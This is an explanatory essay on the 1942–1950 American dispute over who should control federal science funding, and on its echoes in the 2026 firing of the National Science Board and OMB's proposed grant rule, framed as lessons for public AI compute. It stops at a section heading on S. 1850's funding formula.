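# Centralized and Distributed Control of Public AI Research Infrastructure: Lessons from Postwar American Science

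## What was the postwar dispute over federal science?

Between 1942 and 1950, American politicians and scientists argued over how the federal government should pay for research in peacetime and who should control the money. The argument produced the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, and *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report by the engineer Vannevar Bush that American officials still take as a model. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, delivered a report meant as its successor. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios 2026) starts from the letter in which President Franklin Roosevelt asked Bush for advice, and President Trump drew the same comparison when he commissioned the work. Governments are again deciding who controls a costly research resource, this time compute, the computing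 power that researchers and companies need to train, run and study AI systems.

"Control" can mean at least five decisions, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind:

- ownership: who holds legal title to the resource, and so may sell it, lend it or shut it down
- operation: who runs it from day to day
- allocation: who decides which researchers may use it, for how long and for what
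- priorities: who decides which fields or problems come first
- oversight: who can inspect the people making the other decisions, overrule them or dismiss them

Control of any one of these is centralized when one body decides for the whole country, and distributed when several bodies, such as agencies, states or universities, decide separately. Some of the five can be centralized while others are distributed. For example, a foundation in Washington might buy an electron microscope for a state university. Under S. 1850, a bill whose text appears in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946), the United States would own the microscope, but the university would run it because the head of the foundation could not operate any laboratory. Ownership would be centralized and operation distributed. Six senators on the committee opposed the bill and listed sixty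 powers that it would give the foundation's head, with the ban on running laboratories as number 52.

### The wartime system

The dispute grew out of a successful wartime research program. In June 1940, as France fell, Bush, then president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to Roosevelt that civilian scientists work on new weapons. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee that month with Bush in charge, and a year later expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also funded engineering development and medical research. The committee decided at the outset to contract research out to universities and companies instead of running its own laboratories. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls this choice radical for its time. OSRD spent more than $536 million through over 2,500 contracts.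 It funded or coordinated work on radar, the mass production of penicillin and the early research on the atomic bomb.

Most of that money went to a few places, with ten states accounting for 90 percent of both weapons and medical spending. Blevins (2020), in *NSF and postwar US science*, counts slightly fewer contracts, about 2,300, with 321 companies and 142 universities and nonprofit organisations, and names the four largest contractors as MIT, Caltech, Harvard and Columbia. In a table of contract authorisations, most of them from 1943 onward, the radar and rocket divisions account for about $190 million of the $401 million that the weapons branch committed. Most of their share went to MIT for radar and to Caltech for rockets.

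The official reason for concentrating OSRD's contracts was speed. According to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021), OSRD's staff drew up a roster of possible contractors by subject in 1940 and preferred those with people and equipment ready to start, putting quick results ahead of spreading the money. A less flattering explanation is personal ties. The founding members recruited largely from their own networks, and they included the presidents of MIT and Harvard and a physicist from Caltech, whose institutions were three of the four largest contractors. The spending figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because the best-equipped institutions in 1940 were also the ones whose leaders Bush knew. Much of OSRD's history also rests on accounts by the people who ran it, which Gross and Sampat advise reading with caution because those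 people had a policy to defend.

Of the five decisions, OSRD centralized those about priorities and allocation. Its officials took problems from the armed services, split them among subject divisions and chose who would work on each. Contractors remained in charge of operation. MIT, for example, ran the Radiation Laboratory, which did most of the radar work and employed over 4,000 people at its peak.

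### From the first bill to the Act of 1950

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, thought this system served big business too well. Kilgore was a small-town lawyer who admitted to "utter, absolute ignorance" of science (Kevles, *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, 1995). He worried about economic power, and believed that wartime contracts went disproportionately to large firms with little incentive to solve urgent problems quickly, while the war effort wasted the talent of small businesses and independent inventors.

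In 1942 Senator Harley Kilgore introduced the Technology Mobilization Act (S. 2721). It would have created an office with authority over everything from research to production. The office would have taken a census of technical personnel, drafted the people it needed, pooled technical information and funded both research and manufacture. The 1943 version, the Science Mobilization Act (S. 702), was milder and proposed an independent agency to finance research and help spread its results. Some scientists welcomed the money. Others expected bureaucrats to micromanage them, and several witnesses and commentators saw nothing in OSRD that needed fixing. In a twelve-page open letter to Kilgore, reprinted in *Science*, Bush warned against throwing a "monkey wrench" into machinery that was working well. Neither bill got out of committee.

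Despite their later reputations as opponents, Kilgore and Bush both expected federal support for research to continue after the war, and by 1945 hardly anyone in the debate opposed it. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs found that the country had spent about $270 million on research in 1938, only a seventh of it on basic research, meaning work aimed at new knowledge with no immediate use in view. A chemist told its subcommittee that Americans had won 18 Nobel prizes in the sciences and Europeans 113. Universities did much of the country's basic research, but private gifts to them were falling, and Europe, which had supplied many of the discoveries behind wartime technology, was in ruins. The dispute was over how to organise the support. In *The National Science Foundation*, Mazuzan, the agency's own historian, writes that this was also the issue throughout the five years of argument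 that followed.

Kilgore drafted a bill in 1944 for a National Science Foundation that would pay for both basic and applied research. Partly to head him off, Bush persuaded Roosevelt to ask him for a plan, which Roosevelt did in November 1944. Drawing on studies by more than fifty scientists, educators and businessmen, Bush delivered *Science, the Endless Frontier* in July 1945 to Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt. Bush proposed a single foundation to support basic research in universities, medical research, some military research, and scholarships. He wanted scientists to run it and its grants to favour the best investigators.

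The White House released the report on 19 July 1945. The same day, Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington introduced a bill to carry it out, S. 1285, which OSRD staff had drafted with Bush's guidance. Nobody had consulted Kilgore. According to Blevins, he reportedly considered himself "double-crossed". He introduced his own bill, S. 1297, the following Monday.

On 6 September, Truman asked Congress for one federal research agency that would support basic science, the social sciences, medicine and defence research, coordinate the scientific work of other departments, and make the results of federally financed research freely available. His position on the social sciences and open results was much closer to Kilgore's than to Bush's. He also told Congress that nobody could dictate to science or regiment it, a statement both men could have agreed with.

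Kilgore's and Magnuson's subcommittees then heard about a hundred witnesses in nearly four weeks of joint hearings, and in February 1946 the two senators introduced a compromise bill, S. 1850, with six co-sponsors. Before settling on a foundation, the subcommittee had considered three other designs. Congress could have given money to each of the 48 states, but that would have created 48 separate science foundations with nothing to coordinate them. It could have funded colleges in proportion to enrolment, which the subcommittee thought would fragment the effort even more. It could also have built new government laboratories, which the subcommittee thought would probably work but would drain universities of staff and money. The subcommittee wanted "minimum central control", enough to keep a balance among fields, with the research itself left in existing institutions.

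Under S. 1850, the President would appoint a full-time Administrator after hearing the recommendations of a part-time National Science Board. The Board would advise, inspect and publish its criticisms, but the Administrator would make the decisions. The bill would reserve at least 15 percent of research money for defence and at least another 15 percent for medicine, and would distribute a fixed share to the states by formula. It also included the social sciences, with tight limits until the foundation had studied their needs.

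The six dissenting senators accepted federal aid but opposed this form of it. They feared a "czar of science" who could overrule expert advisers. They also feared that universities would come to depend on his money and that professors might then stop criticising the government. They predicted spending of $200 million to $300 million a year, compared with the $40 million Truman had requested for the first year. They wanted any federal aid to universities to follow a fixed rule, so that no official could reward friends. Conservatives were thus making an argument for distributing money automatically that is usually associated with Kilgore.

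S. 1850 did not become law. In 1947 Congress passed S. 526, which gave control of the proposed agency to a part-time board, largely as Bush wished. Truman vetoed it, objecting that it removed the agency from public control. After three more years of bargaining, he signed the National Science Foundation Act on 10 May 1950. Under the Act, the President appoints a director and a National Science Board of 24 part-time members, and the director and board share planning and decisions.

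Congress reached agreement on the National Science Foundation Act of 1950 largely by keeping its wording vague. The Act requires the agency to avoid "undue concentration" of its funds but sets no quota. It names the mathematical, physical, medical, biological and engineering sciences, then adds "other sciences", which may or may not include sociology. While Congress bargained, the Navy, the new Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health took over most of the work that Bush had intended for a single foundation. He had estimated that the foundation would need $33.5 million in its first year, but Congress gave the NSF $225,000 for fiscal 1951.

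| Disputed point | Bush | Kilgore | Truman | The Act of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agency | A part-time board, mainly scientists, which picks the director | A director whom the President appoints | The same, with a presidentially appointed board for advice and policy | The President appoints director and board, who share decisions |
| Geographic spread | Fund the best researchers, wherever they are | Spread part of the money across the states by rule | No position in his 1945 message | Avoid "undue concentration" |
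| Social sciences | Leave them out | Include them | Include them | Not named |
| Kind of research | Basic research, plus medical and some military work; leave other applied work to industry | Basic and applied, planned around social needs | Basic and medical research, and research and development for defence | Mainly basic |
| Patents | Contractors may keep them; the government gets a free licence for its own use | The public gets them, with exceptions | Results free to all | Protect "the public interest" |

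### Who should own the results?

The dispute over patents was as bitter as the one over who should run the agency, though shorter accounts often skip it. It concerned ownership of what research produces, rather than of the laboratories and machines it needs. There was little dispute over scientific papers. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs wanted ordinary publication in journals, and the armed services asked only for exceptions to protect military secrets. Patents were harder to settle because a patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, and the government had been paying for inventions on a new scale since 1940.

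OSRD had used two standard patent clauses. Under the "long form", the contractor kept title to any invention and the government received a royalty-free licence for military use. Under the "short form", the government took title. Industrial firms generally got the long form, while universities and contractors in sensitive fields such as nuclear energy got the short form. Most contracts carried the long form, according to *Whose Drugs Are These?* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Medical contracts were the main exception. They used the short form, which caused little trouble because academic doctors already had a norm against patenting. Some drug companies, however, preferred to cooperate informally, without a contract, to keep their patents clear of any government claim.

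Kilgore's 1942 bill provided for compulsory licensing of any patent that was holding up war production. The government could make the owner license it to other firms for reasonable payment. In 1943 he dropped that and asked for public ownership of every patent from government-funded work since the start of the war. Thurman Arnold, who had recently been the government's chief antitrust lawyer, testified that public funding was needed because private researchers would not spread their knowledge widely. Vice President Henry Wallace thought that every business should have access to what the public had paid for. Kilgore called it "a crying shame" to charge taxpayers a royalty on an invention whose development they had already financed.

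Bush had three answers. First, he said that taking over patents during the war would hinder the war effort, an argument that no longer applied after 1945. Second, he pointed to background rights. A company might have spent years and large sums on a technology before OSRD paid it to make a minor adaptation, which made it hard to say what share of the result belonged to the taxpayer. Kilgore accepted this point, and his 1944 draft let firms keep rights where they had made a significant earlier investment. Third, Bush had argued in a 1941 letter that somebody has to make "the first hazardous investment" that turns an invention into a product, and that few will do so without a patent to protect it. Even so, he conceded to Kilgore that nobody had a fully adequate way of handling such patents for the public's benefit.

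*Science, the Endless Frontier* says little about patents. Bush recommended that the government should normally receive a royalty-free licence for its own purposes, that universities should have no duty to patent, and that the foundation should keep discretion over the rest. He could treat patents as a small question because he had confined the foundation largely to basic research, where they were a minor by-product. Anyone who, like Kilgore, wanted the agency to fund applied work as well had to address them.

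S. 1850 dealt with it at length, in a section that would have bound every federal agency and not just the new foundation. It worked in steps:

1. The foundation would keep a public register of federally financed projects and of the inventions in which the government held rights, and publish the significant findings.
2. Anyone who took federal research money would have to hand over full data on the inventions that resulted.
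3. Patent rights that the government already held would open to everyone, without royalties and without exclusive licences. Future inventions from federally financed research would be "freely dedicated to the public".
4. The head of an agency could let a contractor keep patent rights, but only after making every reasonable effort to get the work done without that concession, and only if the contractor had contributed substantially to the invention from its own research. The government would still receive a free licence for its own use.
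5. A university or other nonprofit body faced two further conditions. The research had to be essential to defence or fall in another field that the President named, and the institution had to license the patent to all comers at a uniform and reasonable royalty.
6. Every quarter the foundation would report each such exception to the President and Congress, with the reasons for it and the sum of federal money involved.
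7. The President could withhold any of this information for reasons of national security.

The subcommittee reported that no witness had disagreed with the principle that the results of research paid for entirely by the government should be open to all. But within six weeks the War Department made its support conditional on a rewritten patent section and an exemption for itself and the Navy. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, wrote that contractors had previously refused to grant more than a non-exclusive licence, that some could not grant more because they had promised rights to their own scientists, and that the rules for nonprofit bodies would exclude institutions such as MIT, whose policy was to retain patents. Patterson knew the contracting business, but he did not say how many contractors had refused. The Navy opposed the patent section altogether. Its officials had found that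 the chance of commercial profit motivated researchers, and they thought that an invention already given away to the public was useless for bargaining with other countries.

The six dissenters gave the example of a state university planning a $500,000 project, with $100,000 from a federal agency, $100,000 from the state, and $300,000 from a manufacturer. Because the bill covered research financed "in whole or in part" by the government, the agency's one-fifth share might give the public a claim to every invention. The dissenters partly conceded that the agency could make an exception for the manufacturer, but the manufacturer would have had to rely on an official's judgment before it knew what the project would produce. They also warned that a student who had once held a federal scholarship might lose the rights to an invention five years later. This argument was weaker, because the bill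 defined scholarships separately from financed research and its patent section did not mention them.

Their best point was practical. If anyone may copy an invention, the firm that develops it bears all the cost, while its rivals can wait until demand is proven. The wartime record lends this some support, but it also suggests that public funding for development could avoid the problem. OSRD's medical branch took title to inventions without much harm to their development, but it also paid for testing and the move into production, so it didn't depend on a company to take the first risk. Bush's licence policy therefore looks sensible if private firms pay for development after the research is finished, but Kilgore's objection to paying twice is hard to answer if the public does.

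In the Act of 1950, Congress left open who would own inventions made with federal money. The Act says only that inventions should reach the public in a way that protects "the public interest". Agencies continued to make their own rules, some claiming ownership and others not, until the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities patent their federally funded discoveries. Issues in Science and Technology traces today's disputes over the price of publicly funded drugs to the question Congress left open.

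### How historians have revised the story

Daniel Kevles did much to complicate Bush's part in the usual account of the dispute, in which Bush stood for free science and Kilgore for political direction. His 1977 article, "The National Science Foundation and the Debate over Postwar Research Policy", treated *Science, the Endless Frontier* as a move in a political contest. He summarised the basic issue as whether the public's representatives would control the agency for the general welfare or scientists would run it mainly to advance science. His 1995 essay describes Kilgore's programme as a "social welfare" approach, with research planned around aims such as help for small business, pollution control and cheap rural electricity. It also identifies Bush as the instigator of Roosevelt's request for the report. By that account, the Roosevelt letter that American officials held up as a precedent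 in 2025 and 2026 was Bush's idea, and he wanted it partly to counter a rival bill.

*Politics on the Endless Frontier* (Kleinman, 1995) shifted attention from science to the economy. In Kleinman's account, Kilgore and his staff believed that monopolies had no incentive to develop new products, and that the government could do better than industry at research on materials in critically short supply. On this reading, Kilgore's main opponent was big business, and Bush became an opponent because OSRD's contracts and patent terms favoured large companies.

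Jessica Wang (1995), in *Liberals, the progressive left and the political economy of postwar American science*, finds a group of liberal and left-wing scientists who wanted neither military patronage nor rule by a scientific elite. Her finding corrects the account of the dispute as a duel in which scientists backed Bush. These scientists supported a director appointed by the President because they saw presidential control as the way to tie research to voters' wishes, according to the summary in JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*. Bush himself told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible", which is hard to reconcile with the view that he wanted no political accountability at all. The group behind his report was also less uniform than its reputation suggests. Backhouse and Maas describe one of his advisory committees, whose assistant secretary was the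 economist Paul Samuelson, as a place where different conceptions of science clashed.

Writers still disagree about who won. Issues in Science and Technology puts the final Act much closer to Bush's position on funding, governance and autonomy. AEI's *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past* acknowledges Bush's influence on the NSF but notes that the President appoints its director, as Kilgore had proposed. Much of the disagreement disappears when each decision is considered separately. Bush lost on oversight but largely won on priorities and allocation, since the NSF's early leaders relied on scientists to judge proposals and set directions. The two camps hardly disputed who would carry out the research, because both wanted universities to do it. Congress postponed the question of who would own inventions.

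Kevles doubts that any of this took politics out of science. Defence agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied some 90 percent of federal research money in the NSF's early years. Bush had not planned this, but scientists still had wide latitude and money still went to those with strong reputations, much as he had hoped. Kevles sees putting national security first, giving scientists that latitude, and leaving the use of their results to the market as political decisions that a later Congress could reverse. By 1965 the political scientist Don K. Price already remarked that Kilgore's central ideas were "slipping up on us again".

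## Who should a public research agency answer to?

Truman vetoed S. 526 on 6 August 1947. He accepted the bill's purpose but objected that part-time members, whom he could appoint but not effectively supervise, would run a federal agency. The question of who should control the National Science Foundation arose again in 2026, when President Trump dismissed its board and his budget office proposed that political appointees approve research grants.

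### How S. 526 would have worked

Truman (1947) described the bill's machinery in the memorandum that explained his veto:

1. The President would appoint 24 members with the Senate's consent, and they would hold all the foundation's powers. They would serve part-time and had to meet only once a year.
2. Every two years the 24 would choose nine of their own number as an executive committee and act through it. The nine would also be part-time, with six required meetings a year.
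3. The executive committee would appoint the director, unless the 24 preferred to do it themselves. It would also decide what powers the director had and supervise their use.
4. The foundation could create any number of divisions, each with a part-time committee. These committees would give advice, but they would also "exercise and perform the powers and duties" of their divisions. The one for national defence could have up to 36 members, half of them from the armed services.
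5. Special commissions of six scientists and five members of the public would survey the research in a field, recommend a programme and watch over it. The bill named three commissions and let the foundation add more.
6. The director would chair a committee of officials from other departments, which would collect data on all federal research and advise the President and the departments.

The President would have appointed only the foundation's 24 members. Those members would have elected an executive committee, and under it, a divisional committee that the foundation appointed might have decided questions about physics.

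### Truman's objections

Truman first argued that S. 526 would leave him no means of meeting his constitutional responsibility to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The bill would give authority to 24 part-time officers whom he could not effectively hold responsible, and it would put two layers of part-time boards between him and the director. He would have even less control over the divisions and commissions.

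He also objected to losing the power of appointment, since the members would choose the full-time head of an important agency and more than 70 other part-time officials with governmental powers. He thought the interdepartmental committee especially unwise because coordinating the departments is the President's job, and the bill would have given part of it to a director the President had not picked.

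Truman's objection about conflict of interest should carry weight even with people who distrust presidents. The foundation would choose who got its grants, and the qualifications for membership meant that most members would work for institutions eligible to receive them. Truman thought this would inevitably raise suspicions of favouritism, however honest the members were. He considered this unfair to the members and to universities, which deserved to know that somebody impartial was judging their claims.

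He proposed that full-time officers make the decisions and eminent scientists advise them, as they already did in other large government programmes. This would only partly solve the problem, because an official who can't judge a physics proposal has to rely on physicists, and most of them work for institutions that want the money. But the person making the final decision would at least have no stake in it.

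Truman overstated his case when he called the foundation "divorced from control by the people", since he would have appointed all 24 members himself, subject to Senate approval. But he would have had no way to correct them afterwards. Research could also go on much as before after his veto, because Congress had given the foundation no new money, only the possibility of transfers from other agencies.

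### The replies

The bill's defenders worried about capture too, but they expected it to come from politicians. *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?* (Mills, 2026) sets out their arguments. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a friend of Bush, admitted to Congress that spending the money wisely would be difficult, "human nature being what it is". He therefore favoured a board, which he thought was more likely to be impartial than a single administrator and would be "hard to get at and harder still to push around". Conant conceded that government had little experience of such boards, though universities used them all the time. But he said federal grants for fundamental research were also new and justified a new kind of organisation.

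Robert Taft, a conservative Republican senator, fought hardest against letting the President appoint the director. He was confident that a director chosen that way would face "all kinds of political pressure". Alexander Smith, the New Jersey Republican who introduced the bill, based his argument on the character of scientists, who he thought did not care who paid them. One of Kilgore's allies replied that politicians had just as much moral character as scientists. Smith's argument was the weakest of the three, since the case for a board shouldn't depend on its members being better people than everyone else.

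Bush disliked what he saw as the New Deal's tendency to build "a great bureaucratic organization controlling everything in sight", and he wanted government to support research without controlling it. He had less faith in scientists than Smith did. In 1953 he told a colleague privately that it would be "fatal" if the public came to think scientists were using federal agencies to channel money to themselves.

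Both camps expected somebody to try to capture the agency. Truman was more afraid of the people who would receive its money, while Taft and Conant were more afraid of political officeholders. The question of which danger is greater is partly factual, and the NSF's later history gives some evidence.

### The compromise of 1950

The Act of 1950 divided the powers that S. 526 had concentrated in the members. Mills quotes its main provisions:

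- Membership. The 24 members had to be "eminent" in the basic sciences, medical science, engineering, agriculture, education or public affairs. This was Bush's idea of choosing people for distinction. Kilgore had wanted seats for labour, industry and small business, and got little beyond the mention of agriculture.
- Terms. Members would serve for six years, longer than a President's term.
- Appointment. The Senate would have to consent to the President's choices for both the board and the director. Presidential choice of the director met Truman's main demand.
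- Policy. The board would set the foundation's policies and oversee the director.
- Approval. In his core duties the director could take no final action unless "in each instance the Board has reviewed and approved" it. This met Taft's main demand.
- Delegation. The board could hand some of its powers to the director.

Taft accepted a presidential appointee because the director would be "subject to the direction of the board", especially in awarding research money. Truman (1950) said the new law had "satisfactorily met the objections" in his veto. Each was right about a different clause, but the law left Truman's objection about conflict of interest unresolved, and his signing statement does not mention this. Many of the board's members would still come from institutions that applied for grants, and the board could now veto the director's decisions.

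### From governing to advising

The board used its powers less fully than Taft had expected. Mills writes that it came to work like an ordinary advisory body, and that Congress amended the law in places to match, but he doesn't say why. Workload is a likely reason. A part-time board could hardly review every action of an agency whose tiny first budget grew to several billion dollars, and the delegation clause let it lawfully pass the work on. The board still helped approve major awards, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026).

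Congress then weakened the compromise. A streamlining act of 2011, which became law in 2012, ended Senate confirmation for many federal posts, including seats on the board, so the President alone chose the members from then on. Even Bush's 1945 plan had provided for Senate confirmation.

By 2026 the board had much less influence than its legal powers implied. Victor McCrary, its last chair before its members were fired, said that NSF leaders had orders not to share the agency's spending plans with anybody, "including the board". According to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026), several members told *Nature* that the orders came from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

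| | S. 526, vetoed in 1947 | Act of 1950 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | President alone |
| Who chooses the director | The executive committee | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent; no confirmed director since April 2025 |
| Who decides on grants | The members, through their committees | The director, with the board's approval | The director and staff; the board has a part in major awards |

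### Arthrex and the firing of the board

On 24 April 2026 the Presidential Personnel Office emailed all 22 sitting members to end their appointments immediately. They had planned to meet within two weeks and were finishing a report on the state of American science. The White House gave no reason at first, then cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling.

*Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026) explains that the ruling concerned patent judges whom the Senate had not confirmed. The Court held that a Senate-confirmed superior must be able to review the decisions of such "inferior officers", and it gave that power to the director of the Patent and Trademark Office.

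Applied to the National Science Board, the argument is that the law gives members real authority, since they set the foundation's policies, but the Senate has not confirmed them since the streamlining act. No confirmed official can overrule them either, because the law puts the board above the director. Mills takes the argument seriously because of this last point. Congress would have to rewrite the law before the NSF could adopt the remedy the Court gave the Patent Office.

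One good reply is that the ruling may not apply. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, told Taylor that the board knew about *Arthrex* and had taken care to present its positions as recommendations, so in practice it was not exercising the authority in dispute. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, also doubted that the ruling applied, as did some of the experts Harvey (2026) consulted for *White House cites Supreme Court case to justify science purge*. A court might still go by the text of the law rather than the board's habits. A stronger reply is that even if the ruling does apply, dismissing the members does not fix the defect, because any successors the President appoints in the same way will have it too. In *Arthrex*, the Court left the patent judges in their jobs and changed who could review their work.

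The White House promised to work with Congress on the statute but a week later had not explained what it wanted to change. In June the Democratic representatives Ro Khanna and Haley Stevens wrote to the NSF and the personnel office demanding answers (IANS, *China gains edge as Trump sacks science board, Democrats warn*, 2026). No one seems to have sued over the dismissals themselves. The nearest case is a lawsuit that researchers and faculty filed on 9 November against the NSF's plan to close its social science unit in fiscal 2027. They call the closure a unilateral decision that broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies must make decisions (Spitalniak, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*, 2026). The unit funds 64 percent of American social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund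 Unit*. Under the 1950 design, the board would naturally have considered whether to close it.

The NSF also has no confirmed director. Trump nominated Jim O'Neill, an investor and former health official, but as of mid-November the Senate health committee had held no hearing on him in more than eight months, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 16, 2026* (2026). The official who had been doing the job for over a year planned to retire in early December. The committee scheduled a vote for 18 November, and two Democratic senators asked for a hearing first. The Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, pulled the vote that morning because he was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", according to SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026). The NSF also leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which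 gives researchers access to AI computing, so the vacancy extends to that programme.

### The proposal to let appointees approve grants

Five weeks after the firing, OMB and more than 40 agencies proposed a rule that reaches past the leadership of agencies to individual grants. It would carry out an executive order of August 2025. Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), a law firm's summary, and Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, describe what would happen to an application:

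1. Experts would review it as they do now, but their judgment "remains advisory".
2. Before the agency issued the award, a senior political appointee, or somebody whom the appointee designated, would review it. The reviewer would have to use independent judgment and could not routinely defer to the experts.
3. The award would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" and avoid a list of forbidden purposes, one of which is promoting "anti-American values".
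4. Afterwards the agency could suspend the grant for up to 90 days whenever it found this to be in its interest. It could also end a grant that no longer served its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination".

The last step matters a great deal for research that takes several years, because a scientist could win a grant under one President and lose it under the next without having done anything wrong. Judges had found the administration's abrupt cancellation of thousands of grants in 2025 illegal, and many observers read the executive order as a response. The rule would give agencies written authority to make similar cancellations.

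OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) presents the change as a way to stop agencies wasting taxpayers' money and to hold recipients accountable for failures. In the proposal's background section, OMB also alleges that the Biden administration favoured certain identity groups. The Defense of Freedom Institute (2026) welcomed a return to "merit-based decision-making". Opponents thought the change would do the reverse, and the Union of Concerned Scientists called it a "political loyalty test". OMB received almost half a million responses, and some opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

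Congress temporarily blocked the rule. Senate negotiators put the block in a bipartisan stopgap spending bill that also granted some of Trump's requests (Roll Call, *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48. Trump signed it on 2 September (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). Section 157 bars OMB from issuing or finalising the rule, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December.

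The rule's future is therefore unsettled in early December. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' organisation that opposes the rule, says the NSF has dropped the provisions of its draft guidance that rested only on OMB's proposal. Other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their policies. Another campaign appeal, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, says none of the funding bills before Congress would renew the block. If Congress passes no new block, OMB can finalise the rule after 11 December, and the lawsuits would probably start then.

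### How the predictions of 1947 turned out

S. 526 never took effect, so nobody can test it directly. The 75-year record of a compromise between the two designs does not fully support either side.

Truman expected that a President could not hold a part-time board responsible, but in 2026 a President removed one by email. The members were far less insulated than Truman had feared, although dismissing a board is a cruder power than directing it, so the removal doesn't completely refute him. The board's shift to an advisory role fits his view that part-time members can't run an agency.

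The record on conflict of interest is mixed. When the board was fired, its chair and vice chair were both senior administrators at the Catholic University of America, according to National Catholic Register's *Trump Fires National Science Foundation Board, Including 2 Catholic Scientists*. Truman had described just this situation. Yet the White House rested its case on *Arthrex*, though it had every reason to mention favouritism if it had evidence of any. The members may have behaved well, or they may have had too little say over individual grants for anyone to bother accusing them. Because of the second possibility, the lack of accusations can't show that a board with the powers in S. 526 would have been safe from favouritism.

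Truman's belief that scientists could do enough as advisers looks worse now than it did for most of the period. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has dismissed hundreds of outside experts since Trump returned to office. *Nature* counted more than 100 scientific advisory committees that the administration had dissolved or merged by spring 2026. The National Science Board's legal powers gave it no better protection than those committees had.

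This also counts against Conant's argument. His board, supposedly "harder still to push around", lasted more than seven decades and then disappeared in a day. He might answer that Congress had weakened it by then, and that a board that chose its own director would have been stronger. That is possible, but the president would also have appointed the board's members under S. 526.

Taft's prediction that NSF leaders would come under political pressure has held up best. The order to hide spending plans from the board is a clear example. Taft relied on the board's power over the director to guard against such pressure, but that safeguard failed. Mills concludes that Bush's side looks prescient about presidential power, while Truman's side was right that permanent federal funding would turn scientists into one more group competing for public money. However, most of the evidence against Truman comes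 from one administration, and presidents of both parties had left the arrangement alone for decades before it.

### The case for presidential control

The argument for presidential control rests on accountability, whoever is President. Voters can punish a President for misusing public research money, but they cannot punish a board. A full-time official who answers to the President can be blamed by name and has no university employer that might want a grant. Deciding which fields deserve support is also a political choice, and leaving it to experts can hide that. Mills, who opposes the administration's methods, grants much of this. He thinks weak accountability has arguably helped make federal science insular and averse to risk, and that OMB's proposal "hits on something real".

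The case for presidential control is much stronger for oversight than for allocating grants. Truman wanted a director he could appoint and hold responsible. He also wanted universities to know that the government would judge their claims on "a completely impartial and objective basis". A rule that tests every grant against the President's priorities goes well beyond what he asked for and is hard to reconcile with that assurance. Supporters can reply that people voted for the President's priorities, and that a President without some control over grants has little control over the agency. But a President can set priorities by choosing fields and programmes, and leave experts to choose among the proposals within them. Reviewing individual awards mainly adds the power to turn down particular people and institutions.

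Review by appointees also poses a practical difficulty, because the National Institutes of Health alone funds tens of thousands of grants a year, and many experts told Vergano that appointees may lack the knowledge to judge them. Letting appointees name a designee would ease the workload but weaken the claim that somebody accountable to the President had made the decision. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) adds that nobody could review an appointee's refusal, so an official could punish an applicant for unrelated reasons and call it a question of priorities. The Center campaigns against the rule, but this objection rests on the rule's design, not on the Center's account of the administration's motives.

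### Accountability to Congress

Mills thinks Congress would be a better overseer than either scientists or the President. He wants it to restore Senate confirmation of the board, which would solve the *Arthrex* problem and stop a President from filling the seats alone. He thinks Congress should also consider whether the board should govern or only advise, and whether to give seats to a wider range of interests, as Kilgore wished, instead of simply reinstating the old members. He argues that Congress represents more of the country's views than one President can, and that policies reached through bargaining last longer. Presidential control, in his view, would let science policy swing with "ideological fashions every four to eight years".

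Later events lend his view some support. The votes against the grant rule were lopsided and bipartisan, and the chairman who halted O'Neill's nomination is from the President's own party. Congress kept Senate confirmation for the director, and it still works as a check on that post.

The objections come from the same record. Congress voluntarily gave up confirmation of the board to save itself work. Its block on the grant rule lasts 100 days. Senator Patty Murray regretted that the stopgap left out limits on "pocket rescissions", in which a President holds back money until it expires. A Senate committee can leave an agency without a confirmed head for months by neither holding a hearing nor voting, which does little to make anyone accountable. Mills admits that Congress tends to use its powers reactively.

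His main proposal also has a gap, because confirmation covers appointment but not removal. A President could still dismiss all the members and leave the seats empty. To prevent a repeat of April 2026, Congress would have to specify the grounds on which a President may remove a member, and how far the Constitution lets it restrict that power is disputed. Requiring the Senate's consent for replacements would do less but would still help, because a President who dismissed the board could not fill it with allies unless the Senate agreed.

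## Should research money be spread across the country?

Whoever controls a research agency has to balance funding the strongest applicants against making sure that every region gets something. Kilgore wanted Congress to make part of that decision in advance, so that no director or board could undo it. S. 1850, the compromise bill of 1946, would have distributed at least a quarter of the foundation's non-defence research money to the states by formula.

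### The formula in S. 1850

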